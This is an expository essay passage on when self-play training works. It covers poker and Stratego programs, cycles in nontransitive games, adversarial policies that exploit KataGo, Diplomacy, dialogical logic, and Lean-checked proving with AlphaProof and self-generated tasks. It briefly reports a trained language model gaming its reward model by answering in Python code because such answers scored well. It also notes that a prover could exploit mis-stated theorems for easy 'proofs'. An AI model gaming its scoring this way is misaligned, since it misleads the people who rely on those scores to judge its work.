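Several later programs combine self-play and search in a more general way. ReBeL, described in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), reached superhuman play in two-player no-limit hold'em using much less expert knowledge than earlier poker programs. It has been proven to approach an equilibrium, but only in two-player zero-sum games. *Student of Games* (2021) describes a single algorithm that plays chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game about chasing a hidden fugitive. The algorithm beat the strongest openly available program at two-player no-limit hold'em. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where players can't see the whole board.

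ReBeL's networks need an input for every hand a player might hold. That works in hold'em, which has 1,326 possible hands. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many for this approach.

Sokota and colleagues built a program called Ataraxos that avoids going through every possibility. One network learns by self-play to choose moves and predict results, and a second learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game, the program samples some likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves against each, and shifts its policy towards the moves that did well. In training, large changes to the policy can make the two sides cycle through the same strategies, so the researchers gradually made the changes smaller and weakened a term that keeps the policy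 from becoming too extreme.

In 2025 the program Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks, could look for weaknesses between games, and knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him. Twenty games is a small sample, but the lead is large, and the program also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to that year's world championship. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas an earlier industrial Stratego project cost millions and did not surpass the best humans.

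In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used an even plainer method on an online strategy game with hidden information. Their program trained for seven days on four graphics processors, learning only from wins and losses. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. The second score is only about two standard deviations better than even, but the program also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play.

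Self-play can therefore work despite hidden information, but these programs still depend on most of the conditions from the first section. The rules are fixed, every game ends in a result that a program can compute, and simulation is very fast. Straka and colleagues' simulator can produce over 40 million frames a second on one graphics processor. Sokota and colleagues say that their approach suits problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Their second network also needs the simulator because it learns to guess hidden pieces by checking its guesses against the real ones, which are recorded in every self-play game.

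Opposed interests look like the least necessary condition. Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques for Hanabi, a card game in which all the players are on one team, and got better scores than any earlier program. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own, and the team's score depends on how many cards it plays in the right order. This shared score measures how well the team plays. In the first section's altered noughts and crosses, where both sides profit when Cross completes a line, cooperation ruined the game because the shared score no longer had anything to do with playing well.

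## When does self-play fail although the rules are fixed and the result is clear?

A program can beat its previous version every time and still get no better. Suppose a program always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, and a new version trains against it and learns to always play paper. The third version trains against paper and learns scissors, and the fourth learns rock again, which makes it the same as the first. Each new version wins all its games against the one before, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's test for new networks, which required a win rate of only 55%.

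Self-play can fail in games where winning isn't transitive. In a transitive game, if B beats A and C beats B, then C also beats A, so a new version of a program that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call transitive games the natural setting for self-play. In nontransitive games, the same change can make a program better against one opponent and worse against another.

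Cycles also occur in games with many more options. Suppose two generals each divide six soldiers among three battlefields, and whoever has more soldiers on a battlefield wins it. Sending 4, 0 and 2 beats sending 3, 3 and 0 by winning the first and third battlefields. Sending 0, 1 and 5 beats 4, 0 and 2 but loses to 3, 3 and 0, which completes the cycle.

### Keeping the old opponents

A learner can escape the cycle by continuing to play against its past versions. Balduzzi and colleagues tested methods that do this with a population of programs:

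1. Play every member of the population against every other and put the results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a game in which each side picks a member, and find an equilibrium of that game.
3. Train a new program against opponents drawn in the equilibrium proportions, then add it to the population.

If the population contains only rock, the new program learns paper. With rock and paper in the population, the equilibrium is to pick paper every time, so the next program learns scissors. The equilibrium is then to pick each of the three a third of the time, and no new program can do better than break even against that mix, although each member alone is easy to beat. The simple learner went through the same three policies but kept only the last one.

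In tests by Balduzzi and colleagues, this method did much better than self-play. A variant did better still by having members train only against opponents they could already beat or tie, which encouraged them to specialise.

The population of past opponents has to be large enough to cover the cycles in a game, and the number of cycles seems to depend on how well the players play. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, compare a game to a spinning top whose height stands for strength and whose width at any height stands for the number of cycles among players of that strength. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play as badly as possible and few ways to play almost perfectly. In between, many styles beat one another in circles. At the widest part, a learner with too few past opponents can keep cycling through these styles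 without getting stronger. But if its population covers all the styles at that level, a program that beats the whole population must be stronger.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a wide class of games has this shape, and checked for it in nine real two-player games. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, found the same shape in more than 10,000 games between people, and cycling was greatest at middle ratings.

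A Go program far above human level should be near the tip, where a better player beats a worse one almost every time.

### Beating KataGo without being good at Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained new programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it.

The adversary was trained much as AlphaGo Zero was, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so it first faced early versions of KataGo and then stronger ones that searched more. It could query KataGo's network but not read the weights, and it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

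The first adversary exploited the scoring rule. It took one corner and left a few dead stones scattered through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed and the adversary passed too, ending the game. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, dead stones count unless they are captured, so most of KataGo's territory bordered both colours and scored no points. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo had used.

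Two people would have agreed to remove the dead stones, and KataGo would have won, so some Go players suspected that KataGo had passed because it was following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the features that make it follow this custom, and that KataGo had trained under these rules more than under any others. It had lost at the game it was trained to play, though few Go players would call the adversary's win good Go. *Human games*, a collection of game records, includes two games in which Wang beat this adversary by 314.5 and 253.5 points on a board with 361 points.

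Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so the researchers trained a second adversary against it.

The second adversary won by capturing stones. It starts a small group and lets KataGo surround that group with a chain that closes into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo could save the chain by capturing the small group inside it first, as an amateur would. But KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

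This worked in 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo, which ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play far better than any human. With 10 million simulations per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the second adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and this adversary also lost to human amateurs.

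So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. This is rock-paper-scissors again, but here one of the three is among the strongest Go players in the world. A program can therefore be very strong and still be part of a cycle that a determined opponent can find. This is consistent with the spinning top, which allows for some cycles at high levels.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

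### Did the defences hold?

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the adversary lost every game against a version of KataGo that ran only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

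In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions, and built two defences of their own. The table gives the win rates of the new adversaries in both studies.

| Program attacked | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
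| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 4,096 | 75% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

We shouldn't conclude from the table that KataGo got worse between 2023 and 2024, because the adversaries changed too.

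One weakness unrelated to rings was that the December 2023 version of KataGo would needlessly give up two stones in a position where the rule against repetition then stopped it from recapturing. The adversary that exploited this won 91% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary to beat the latest defender and training the defender to beat that adversary. Each defender learned to beat the attacks it had seen. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games against the last defender at 512 simulations per move. At 4,096 it won only 4%, so the training had given the defender some protection. The training also weakened the defender's ordinary play somewhat, and it lost 66% of its games to the undefended network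 it had started from.

The last row of the table shows a test of one explanation for the weakness. KataGo's network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so it may be poor at recognising a ring that stretches across the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate any point directly to any other. The program reached roughly the level of the best humans, but it could still be beaten with rings.

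They suspect that self-play is the cause. If both copies misjudge rings in the same way, neither will try to capture one, so their games contain little that could correct the mistake. Pollack and Blair's mediocre stable states involve the same danger, but this program is superb at almost everything else.

But some evidence suggests that self-play is not the only cause. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained networks on a million games between strong human players. In tests based on 24 of Wang and colleagues' games, the attack had a 70% chance of success against one of these networks, which had the usual design. Mixing in transformer layers reduced this to 24%, but the researchers used old games, not an adversary trained to beat the new network. Rings are rare in human games too, so perhaps any network that sees few of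 them will misjudge them.

Wu gives a similar explanation in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He says the network extends rules of thumb from ordinary groups to rings, where they fail. Rings often confuse people at first too, but people usually get the idea after a few examples. Adding ring positions to the training has corrected the vast majority of KataGo's mistakes about them. But Wu considers the weakness "still unsolved" as a research problem, because there are too many variations to cover by hand.

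### What does "superhuman" mean now?

In ordinary play, KataGo is still better than any human. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a July 2026 match, but he received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 18 points. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he won the deciding game by playing calmly for territory, and said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

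Shin, the best player in the world, needs two extra stones for an even game against KataGo, while Pelrine could give it nine and win. They played different versions of the program, but their results differ mostly because Shin's match tested KataGo in the kind of game that strong players normally produce, while Pelrine looked for the kind in which it plays worst.

Tseng and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, which they call human-robust. Under this standard, an observer who knows everything about a game may hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better than the program. KataGo fails because an amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the group inside the ring.

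It is fair to call a program superhuman because it beats champions, but the word describes its average result against strong players. It doesn't imply that the program understands everything an amateur does, or that it judges unusual positions well. A program's estimate that it is 99% likely to win is much less reliable when the opponent has chosen the position because the program misjudges it.

An equilibrium policy would not have this weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that some idealised versions of self-play provably reach an equilibrium. The real program evidently remained far from one, even after years of training on games with clear results.

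### When the other players aren't copies

In Diplomacy, a program can find an equilibrium and still play badly. Seven players each command a European power before the First World War, write down their orders in secret, and reveal them all at once. Hardly anyone gets far without help, so players have to work together and decide when to betray each other. In the "no-press" version they can't exchange messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

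*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned entirely by self-play and became superhuman in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, one copy of DORA did no better than average against six programs that had learned from human games. When one of those programs played against six copies of DORA instead, it lost by a wide margin.

DORA had learned to play well with copies of itself, but their habits were very different from people's. The same can happen with driving. If everyone keeps left, nobody gains by keeping right, and the reverse is also true, so both conventions are equilibria. A program that practises only with copies of itself may settle on either. It could have a perfect safety record in training and would still crash as soon as it drove in a country that uses the other side.

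Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because even when they have several equilibria, a policy from any of them is safe against every opponent. In games with more players, or where the players' interests partly coincide, a good policy may depend on which equilibrium the others are playing. Self-play still produced a superhuman program for six-player poker, perhaps because the players have less reason to cooperate.

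An earlier program had a milder version of the same problem. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and then trained it further by self-play. The resulting version was stronger among other self-play programs but weaker among programs that imitated humans. Self-play could lead the program away from human habits even though it had started from human games.

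Later researchers therefore kept the human data in use during self-play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes Diplodocus, which gets a penalty when its policy moves away from one that imitates people. In its simplest form, the method looks for the policy π that maximises

expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

where τ is the imitation policy, D measures how far π differs from τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If we know the value Q(a) of each move, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to

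τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people support an ally 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and the program values supporting at 0.5 and attacking at 0.6. If λ is very large, the program copies people and attacks 10% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it attacks about 23% of the time, and if λ is 0.01, it almost always attacks. So the program departs from human habits only where it expects to gain enough. Because it also expects the other players to behave roughly like people, it learns what works against people.

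Diplodocus played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Two versions of it had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Meta's Cicero (2022) then used human data in the full game, in which players negotiate by message. It combined this kind of planning with a language model trained on people's messages.

Diplodocus needed human games to learn which of many workable conventions the other players would follow. A computer can learn the rules and find out who won without them.

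Winning against itself therefore shows only that a program is strong at the game as scored, against opponents like those it met in training. If two copies of a language model practised philosophical debate against each other, they might settle on standards of argument that no human philosopher shares, and their scores wouldn't reveal this.

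## Can reasoning be given fixed rules and an automatic result?

Two copies of a language model could argue about free will forever, and no rule would determine which had won. In 1958 the philosopher Paul Lorenzen proposed a kind of debate that ends when one player has no legal move left and therefore loses. Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed the proposal into dialogical logic, which defines words such as "and" and "implies" by how players may attack and defend statements that contain them.

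A proponent starts by stating a thesis. He and an opponent then take turns, and each move either challenges one of the other player's statements or answers a challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) gives a rule for each logical word, including these four:

| Statement | Challenge | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | Ask for X or for Y (the challenger chooses) | State the half the challenger asked for |
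| X or Y | Ask which | State X or Y (the defender chooses) |
| X implies Y | State X | State Y |
| not X | State X | None |

A statement with no logical words, such as A alone, is elementary. Neither player can challenge an elementary statement, and the proponent may make one only if the opponent has already made it.

Suppose the thesis is "(A and B) implies A".

1. The opponent challenges it by stating "A and B".
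2. The proponent would like to answer with A, but the opponent hasn't stated A by itself yet. So he challenges "A and B" and asks for the left half.
3. The opponent has to state A.
4. The proponent answers the first challenge by stating A too. The opponent has nothing left to challenge or answer, so she loses.

The game is shorter when the thesis is "A implies B". The opponent states A. The proponent would have to answer with B, but he can't because the opponent hasn't stated it. He also can't challenge A, because it is elementary, so he has no move and loses.

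Let A be "every event has an earlier cause" and B be "nobody acts freely". Philosophers who are convinced that A implies B would still lose this game if they defended it, because the meanings of A and B don't affect which moves are legal. They could win by including the missing step in the thesis and defending "(A and (A implies B)) implies B". The opponent must then begin by stating "A and (A implies B)". The proponent asks for each half in turn, then challenges "A implies B" by stating A. The opponent has to answer with B, and the proponent wins by repeating it. This shows only that anyone who accepts the step must accept the conclusion, and the step was what the philosophers disagreed about.

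As games, these dialogues meet all five conditions from the first section. The rules are fixed, a computer can apply them almost instantly, and the last position determines the winner. Lorenz defined the dialogues as two-player zero-sum games that end after finitely many moves. To make sure they end, each player starts by picking a limit on how often they may challenge the same statement. Picking a huge limit gains little, since an opponent who can answer a challenge once can answer it again.

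### Winning one debate and winning them all

A proponent can win with a bad thesis if the opponent plays badly. For example, "A and (A implies A)" is not a truth of logic, because A might be false. If the opponent asks for the left half, the proponent loses, because he would have to state A before she has. But if she asks for the right half, he states "A implies A", she challenges it by stating A, and he wins by repeating A.

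Logicians therefore ask whether the proponent has a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the opponent does. A formula is valid if its logical form alone guarantees that it is true. The central theorem of dialogical logic is that the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is valid. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*, Walter Felscher proved a version of this in 1985 by giving procedures that turn any winning strategy into an ordinary proof and vice versa.

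So a program that played this game perfectly would be a perfect logician. Self-play looks like a sensible way to train one, since the proponent would learn to find proofs and the opponent would learn to find the flaw in a bad thesis, without a person having to judge who had won.

A program trained by self-play couldn't become perfect at the whole logic game, because once formulas can contain "every" and "some", no algorithm can decide in every case whether a formula is valid. The winner of each single game is still always clear. The rules of Go likewise determine who won a game, but not how to play the next one.

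### Someone has to choose the logic

Consider the thesis "A or not A". The opponent asks the proponent which of the two he will defend. He can't state A, because she hasn't stated it yet, so he states "not A". She challenges this by stating A. A challenge to "not" has no answer, and under the rules so far a player may answer only the latest open challenge, and only once. The proponent therefore loses, because he can't go back and answer her first question with A.

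A small change in the rules reverses the result. If players may answer an earlier challenge again, the proponent returns to the question "which?", this time answers A, which the opponent has just stated, and wins.

The stricter rule produces intuitionistic logic, which explains the logical words in terms of proofs. In this logic, you can assert "A or not A" only if you have a way to prove one side or the other. The looser rule produces classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. The theorem about winning strategies holds for both games, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dialogues alone therefore don't provide a foundation for intuitionistic logic. The stricter rule would first have to be justified, as Felscher tried to do.

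Words like "necessarily" leave even more to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several sets of rules for it. The proponent loses "(necessarily A) implies A" under the weakest set and wins it under a slightly stronger one. If "necessarily" means that something could not have been otherwise, he should win, because whatever must be so is so. But philosophers also use the same formal symbol for "it ought to be the case that". The thesis would then imply that people keep every promise they ought to keep, so he should lose. We have to know what we mean before we can pick the rules, and playing more games won't help us work that out.

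### Looking up the facts

Jaakko Hintikka designed a different game, in which the facts do matter. One player, Eloise, tries to show that a sentence is true, and the other, Abelard, that it is false. If the sentence begins with "every", Abelard picks an object. If it begins with "some", Eloise picks one. Abelard chooses which half of an "and" sentence to continue with, Eloise chooses for "or", and the players swap roles at "not". Eventually they reach an elementary sentence and look up whether it is true in a model, a collection of objects together with all the relevant facts about them.

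In the game for the sentence "for every number there is a larger one", Abelard picks a number and Eloise must reply with a larger one. If the model contains only 1, 2 and 3, Abelard can pick 3 and Eloise has no reply. If it contains all the whole numbers, she can always add one to his choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* explains that Eloise has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true in the model. A computer can referee the game for a small model, and teachers have used such programs to explain logical formulas to students.

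Hintikka objected that Lorenzen's dialogues have no contact with anything outside language, and *Dialogue semantics versus game theoretical semantics* (1978) agrees, calling them "parlour games" in that sense. Hintikka's own games have that contact only through a model, which someone has to provide. This causes no problem for whole numbers. But for "every lie is wrong", Abelard might pick a lie told to save a life, and the players would then look up whether the model counts that lie as wrong, which whoever wrote the model has already decided.

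A program can learn from Lorenzen's game which conclusions follow from which premises, and from Hintikka's game which sentences are true if the model is right. But neither game supplies the premises, which philosophers argue about a great deal.

### A proof as a one-player game

Mathematicians mostly agree on their premises and their logic, so mathematics is the obvious place to try automatic scoring. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The thesis that the proponent won above looks like this in Lean:

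```
theorem left_half (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → A := by
  intro h
  exact h.left
```

The first line declares A and B as propositions and gives the statement to prove, with ∧ for "and" and → for "implies". The next two lines are tactics, or steps in the proof. "intro h" assumes "A ∧ B" and names this assumption h, so only A is left to prove. "exact h.left" then completes the proof with the left half of h, which is A. Lean would reject "h.right" here, because the right half of h is B. The two tactics are nearly the proponent's moves from the dialogue, with h in place of the opponent's first statement.

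Lean supplies three of the five conditions at once. Its logic fixes the rules. It also works as a simulator, because for any tactic it works out what would remain to be proved. And the outcome is self-scoring, because a proof is finished when nothing remains. (Users can fill a gap with the word "sorry" while they work, so a complete proof must not contain any.)

The other two conditions are missing. A search for a proof may never end, and Lean gives no signal when a statement has no proof. If a program finds no proof within an hour, one may still exist. Searching for a disproof as well helps, since Lean can check that too, but for a hard problem the program may find neither.

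A program that learns to prove theorems also has no opponent. Self-play can work without opposed interests in team games such as Hanabi, but an opponent helps by keeping the difficulty about right, as it did for Pollack and Blair's backgammon players. Without one, the program needs another source of statements that it can nearly prove.

### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, got its problems from people and its results from Lean. It became well known in July 2024 for its performance on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students, and Thomas Hubert and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the training, which went roughly as follows.

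1. Translate problems. A language model turned about a million problems written in ordinary mathematical language into formal statements. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the result was 80 million statements, which works out at about 80 for each problem.
2. Search. For each statement, AlphaProof looked for a proof or a disproof. A neural network suggested tactics, Lean applied them, and a tree search like AlphaZero's decided which unfinished proofs to continue.
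3. Check. Lean determined whether a proof was complete and correct.
4. Learn. Training on the successful proofs made the network more likely to suggest tactics like those that had worked, which let it prove harder statements in the next round.

The search differs from AlphaZero's in how it rates tactics that split a goal into several parts, all of which need proofs. It rates such a tactic by its hardest part, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, who also worked on AlphaZero and MuZero. To prove something for every whole number by induction, for example, one proves it for 0 and then proves that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. An easy proof for 0 doesn't help if the search can't prove the second part.

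The translations didn't all have to be right. If the language model mistranslated a problem, the result was still a formal statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove, and Lean could still check any proof correctly. The problem was perhaps less interesting, but AlphaProof couldn't learn a false rule of reasoning from it.

*DeepMind's latest* reports that after a few weeks of this training, AlphaProof did well on most problems from past school contests but still struggled with the hardest. The researchers therefore let it keep learning while it worked on a problem. It generated its own variations of the problem, tried to prove them, trained on the proofs it found, and went back to the original. For a problem about all whole numbers, a useful variation might cover only the even ones.

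At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Each solution earned the full seven points, so the programs together scored 28 out of 42. This was one point below the gold medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

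But AlphaProof didn't compete under the same conditions as the students. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the programs took up to three days for some problems. People also translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. The program still had to find the answers as well as prove them. The scores leave little doubt that the training worked.

Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof could go beyond what people had produced, because every new proof came with a reliable result. That similarity matters most here, but the two systems also differ. AlphaProof did not use self-play in the sense of playing against a copy of itself, and its network started as a language model trained on human text, whereas AlphaZero's started with random weights.

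### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't check that the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind.

Fermat's last theorem says that if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Suppose someone formalises this but leaves out the condition that a, b and c are positive. A program could then quickly disprove the statement, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would accept the disproof, which would be valid, but the disproved statement would not be Fermat's theorem.

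The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If a statement contains assumptions that cannot all be true, such as a number that is both less than 3 and more than 5, then anything follows from them. A program would find a proof, Lean would confirm it, and the result would look like a success. A program that searches millions of statements for easy proofs will find any such mistakes fairly quickly, much as the adversary that beat KataGo found an easy win by exploiting the way Go programs count dead stones.

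People have to catch these errors by reading the statement and the definitions behind it. *The Age of Proofs is over* (Rischel, 2024), a post prompted by AlphaProof's Olympiad result, quotes the mathematician Yuri Manin, who thought that the precision of mathematics lies first of all in its definitions. He considered everything else that makes mathematics rigorous, even proof, "secondary".

Still, reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translates whole research papers into Lean. The researchers gave it two recent papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős, along with a separate file containing formal statements of the theorems it had to prove. The system proved all seven target theorems without gaps, producing 258 lemmas and theorems in total across thousands of lines of Lean. To confirm that the seven theorems hold,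 a reader has to check only their statements and the definitions they use, because Lean checks the proofs. Keeping the targets in a separate file also makes it harder for a system to substitute an easier theorem unnoticed.

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but people also have to judge whether it is new and whether anyone can learn something from it, as an earlier Erdős problem shows. On 6 January 2026, Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic, produced a formal proof for problem 728, working from a response by the language model GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. People had to search for earlier solutions to support the claim that there were none. The proof existed only in Lean, so someone ran Aristotle again to simplify it, and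 the paper then explains the result in prose.

In philosophy, much more would depend on the definitions. Suppose we define a free action as one that a person does because she wants to. We could then prove in a few lines of Lean that an action can be free even if earlier events caused it. The proof would be correct, but a philosopher who thinks such actions are unfree would say that we had defined the wrong thing. We could use Lean to confirm that she had understood our definition, but not to decide whose definition to use.

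### Programs that write their own exercises

AlphaProof relied on a million problems written by humans. Since 2025, several projects have had language models write the problems as well as solve them. These projects differ mainly in how they check whether the model has solved a problem.

Running computer code provides the strictest check. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model that alternates between proposing tasks and solving them. Each task involves a short program, an input and an output. The model has to find the output from the program and input, the input from the program and output, or the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. A computer runs the proposed program to check that it works and gives consistent results, and later runs code again to check the answer.

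Rewarding the proposer for hard tasks alone would lead it to propose impossible ones. Its reward is therefore

1 − s if s > 0, and 0 if s = 0,

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the proposer gets 0.875. If all eight succeed it gets nothing, and if all eight fail it also gets nothing. The best task is one that the solver can only just manage, so the tasks get harder as the solver improves. This does the job that an equally strong opponent does in backgammon or Go.

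The average score of a model with 7 billion weights rose by 10.2 points across a set of mathematics and coding tests, and by 15.2 points on the mathematics tests alone. The gains on mathematics are the most interesting result, because the model practised only on code. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. The name *Absolute Zero* refers only to the lack of human-written tasks in this stage of training, as the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. But the proposer's reward measures only difficulty, so it would be just as high for an obscure puzzle that nobody has any reason to solve.

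A second approach returns to games, where the rules decide who wins. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a three-card game much like the one between Ann and Ben. A model with 4 billion weights that practised only Kuhn poker improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning. It did better than a model trained to imitate 25,000 games by an expert player. Presumably some habits that help in poker, such as going through the possible cases, also help elsewhere.

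The training was fragile, however. A win from the better seat is weaker evidence that the model played well. When the researchers didn't correct for this, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning before it moved, and its performance on the mathematics tests collapsed. They fixed this by comparing each result with the average for that game and seat. So a program can learn the wrong thing even from perfectly reliable results.

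*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside check. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another copy answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct. The challenger gets its highest reward when about half of the answers agree with the most common one, which suggests the question is neither too easy nor too hard. A model with 4 billion weights improved by about 6.5 points on mathematics tests.

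Treating the most common answer as correct works as long as the model is right more often than it makes any one mistake. If six of ten attempts make the same mistake, that mistake is marked correct and the model trains on it. The researchers estimated that as the questions got harder, the share of most common answers that were right fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. AlphaProof may fail to prove harder statements, but it won't receive a wrong answer marked as right.

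A majority vote measures agreement, which is a decent guide to truth only when the voters tend to make different errors. Copies of one model have the same training, so they will share many errors. Experts can also share an error, as those who agreed about Joe Sylvester's 4-4 in backgammon probably did.

*Language Self-Play* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game whose result is harder to check. A challenger writes instructions of any kind, a solver follows them, and a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer scores the response. A small model trained this way followed instructions about as well as one trained on human-written instructions. But the game could also degenerate. With one reward model, the solver began answering most requests in Python code, even when code was no use, because such answers scored well. The researchers added a second reward, assigned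 by the model itself, for the quality of the whole exchange.

Here a judge has replaced the rule. Judges also replaced it in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (Bailey, 2025), where models discussed questions without agreed answers and the judges then compared their responses in pairs. Whether such verdicts can stand in for a result is a separate problem, but the order of these experiments suggests that we can safely let a program train for longer when its score depends less on the program itself or on its ability to please.

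### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), a paper on AI-generated mathematics, cites them as a collection of manuscripts and Lean formalisations. Many of the results come with a Lean proof, and OpenAI warns that those without one could contain errors.

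If a result comes with a complete Lean proof, the reader needs to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Without one, she has to follow the whole argument, and a single mistake may invalidate the result. A specialist might need weeks to check one difficult manuscript, and a model can evidently write them much faster than that, so unchecked manuscripts may pile up.

The same division appears in other recent work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open and human experts then evaluated its findings. Experts did not need to evaluate the proofs of LeanMarathon's seven theorems. The difference is even larger for training than for readers, because a program can learn from Lean's checks of millions of attempts, more than any group of experts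 could read.

This doesn't make the experts' judgment arbitrary. A mathematician who approves a proof written in prose is in effect predicting that someone could fill in every step, and formalising the proof tests that prediction. Go players can likewise test their agreement that a stone is dead by playing on. A philosopher who finds an argument about free will convincing may also be predicting that its conclusion follows from its premises. Lean could test that prediction, but not any judgment she also makes that the premises are true.

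## Which of these conditions does philosophy lack?

Philosophers who disagree about free will mostly disagree about premises, and Lean can't check whether premises are true. Self-play could help with those disagreements only if arguing about premises were enough like playing a game. The games in which self-play worked had fixed rules, simulations that took little compute, results that could be scored automatically, a definite end and, in most cases, players with opposed interests. Philosophy falls short on nearly all of these conditions, but an engineer could fairly easily make up for some of the shortfalls.

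### Arguing about the rules

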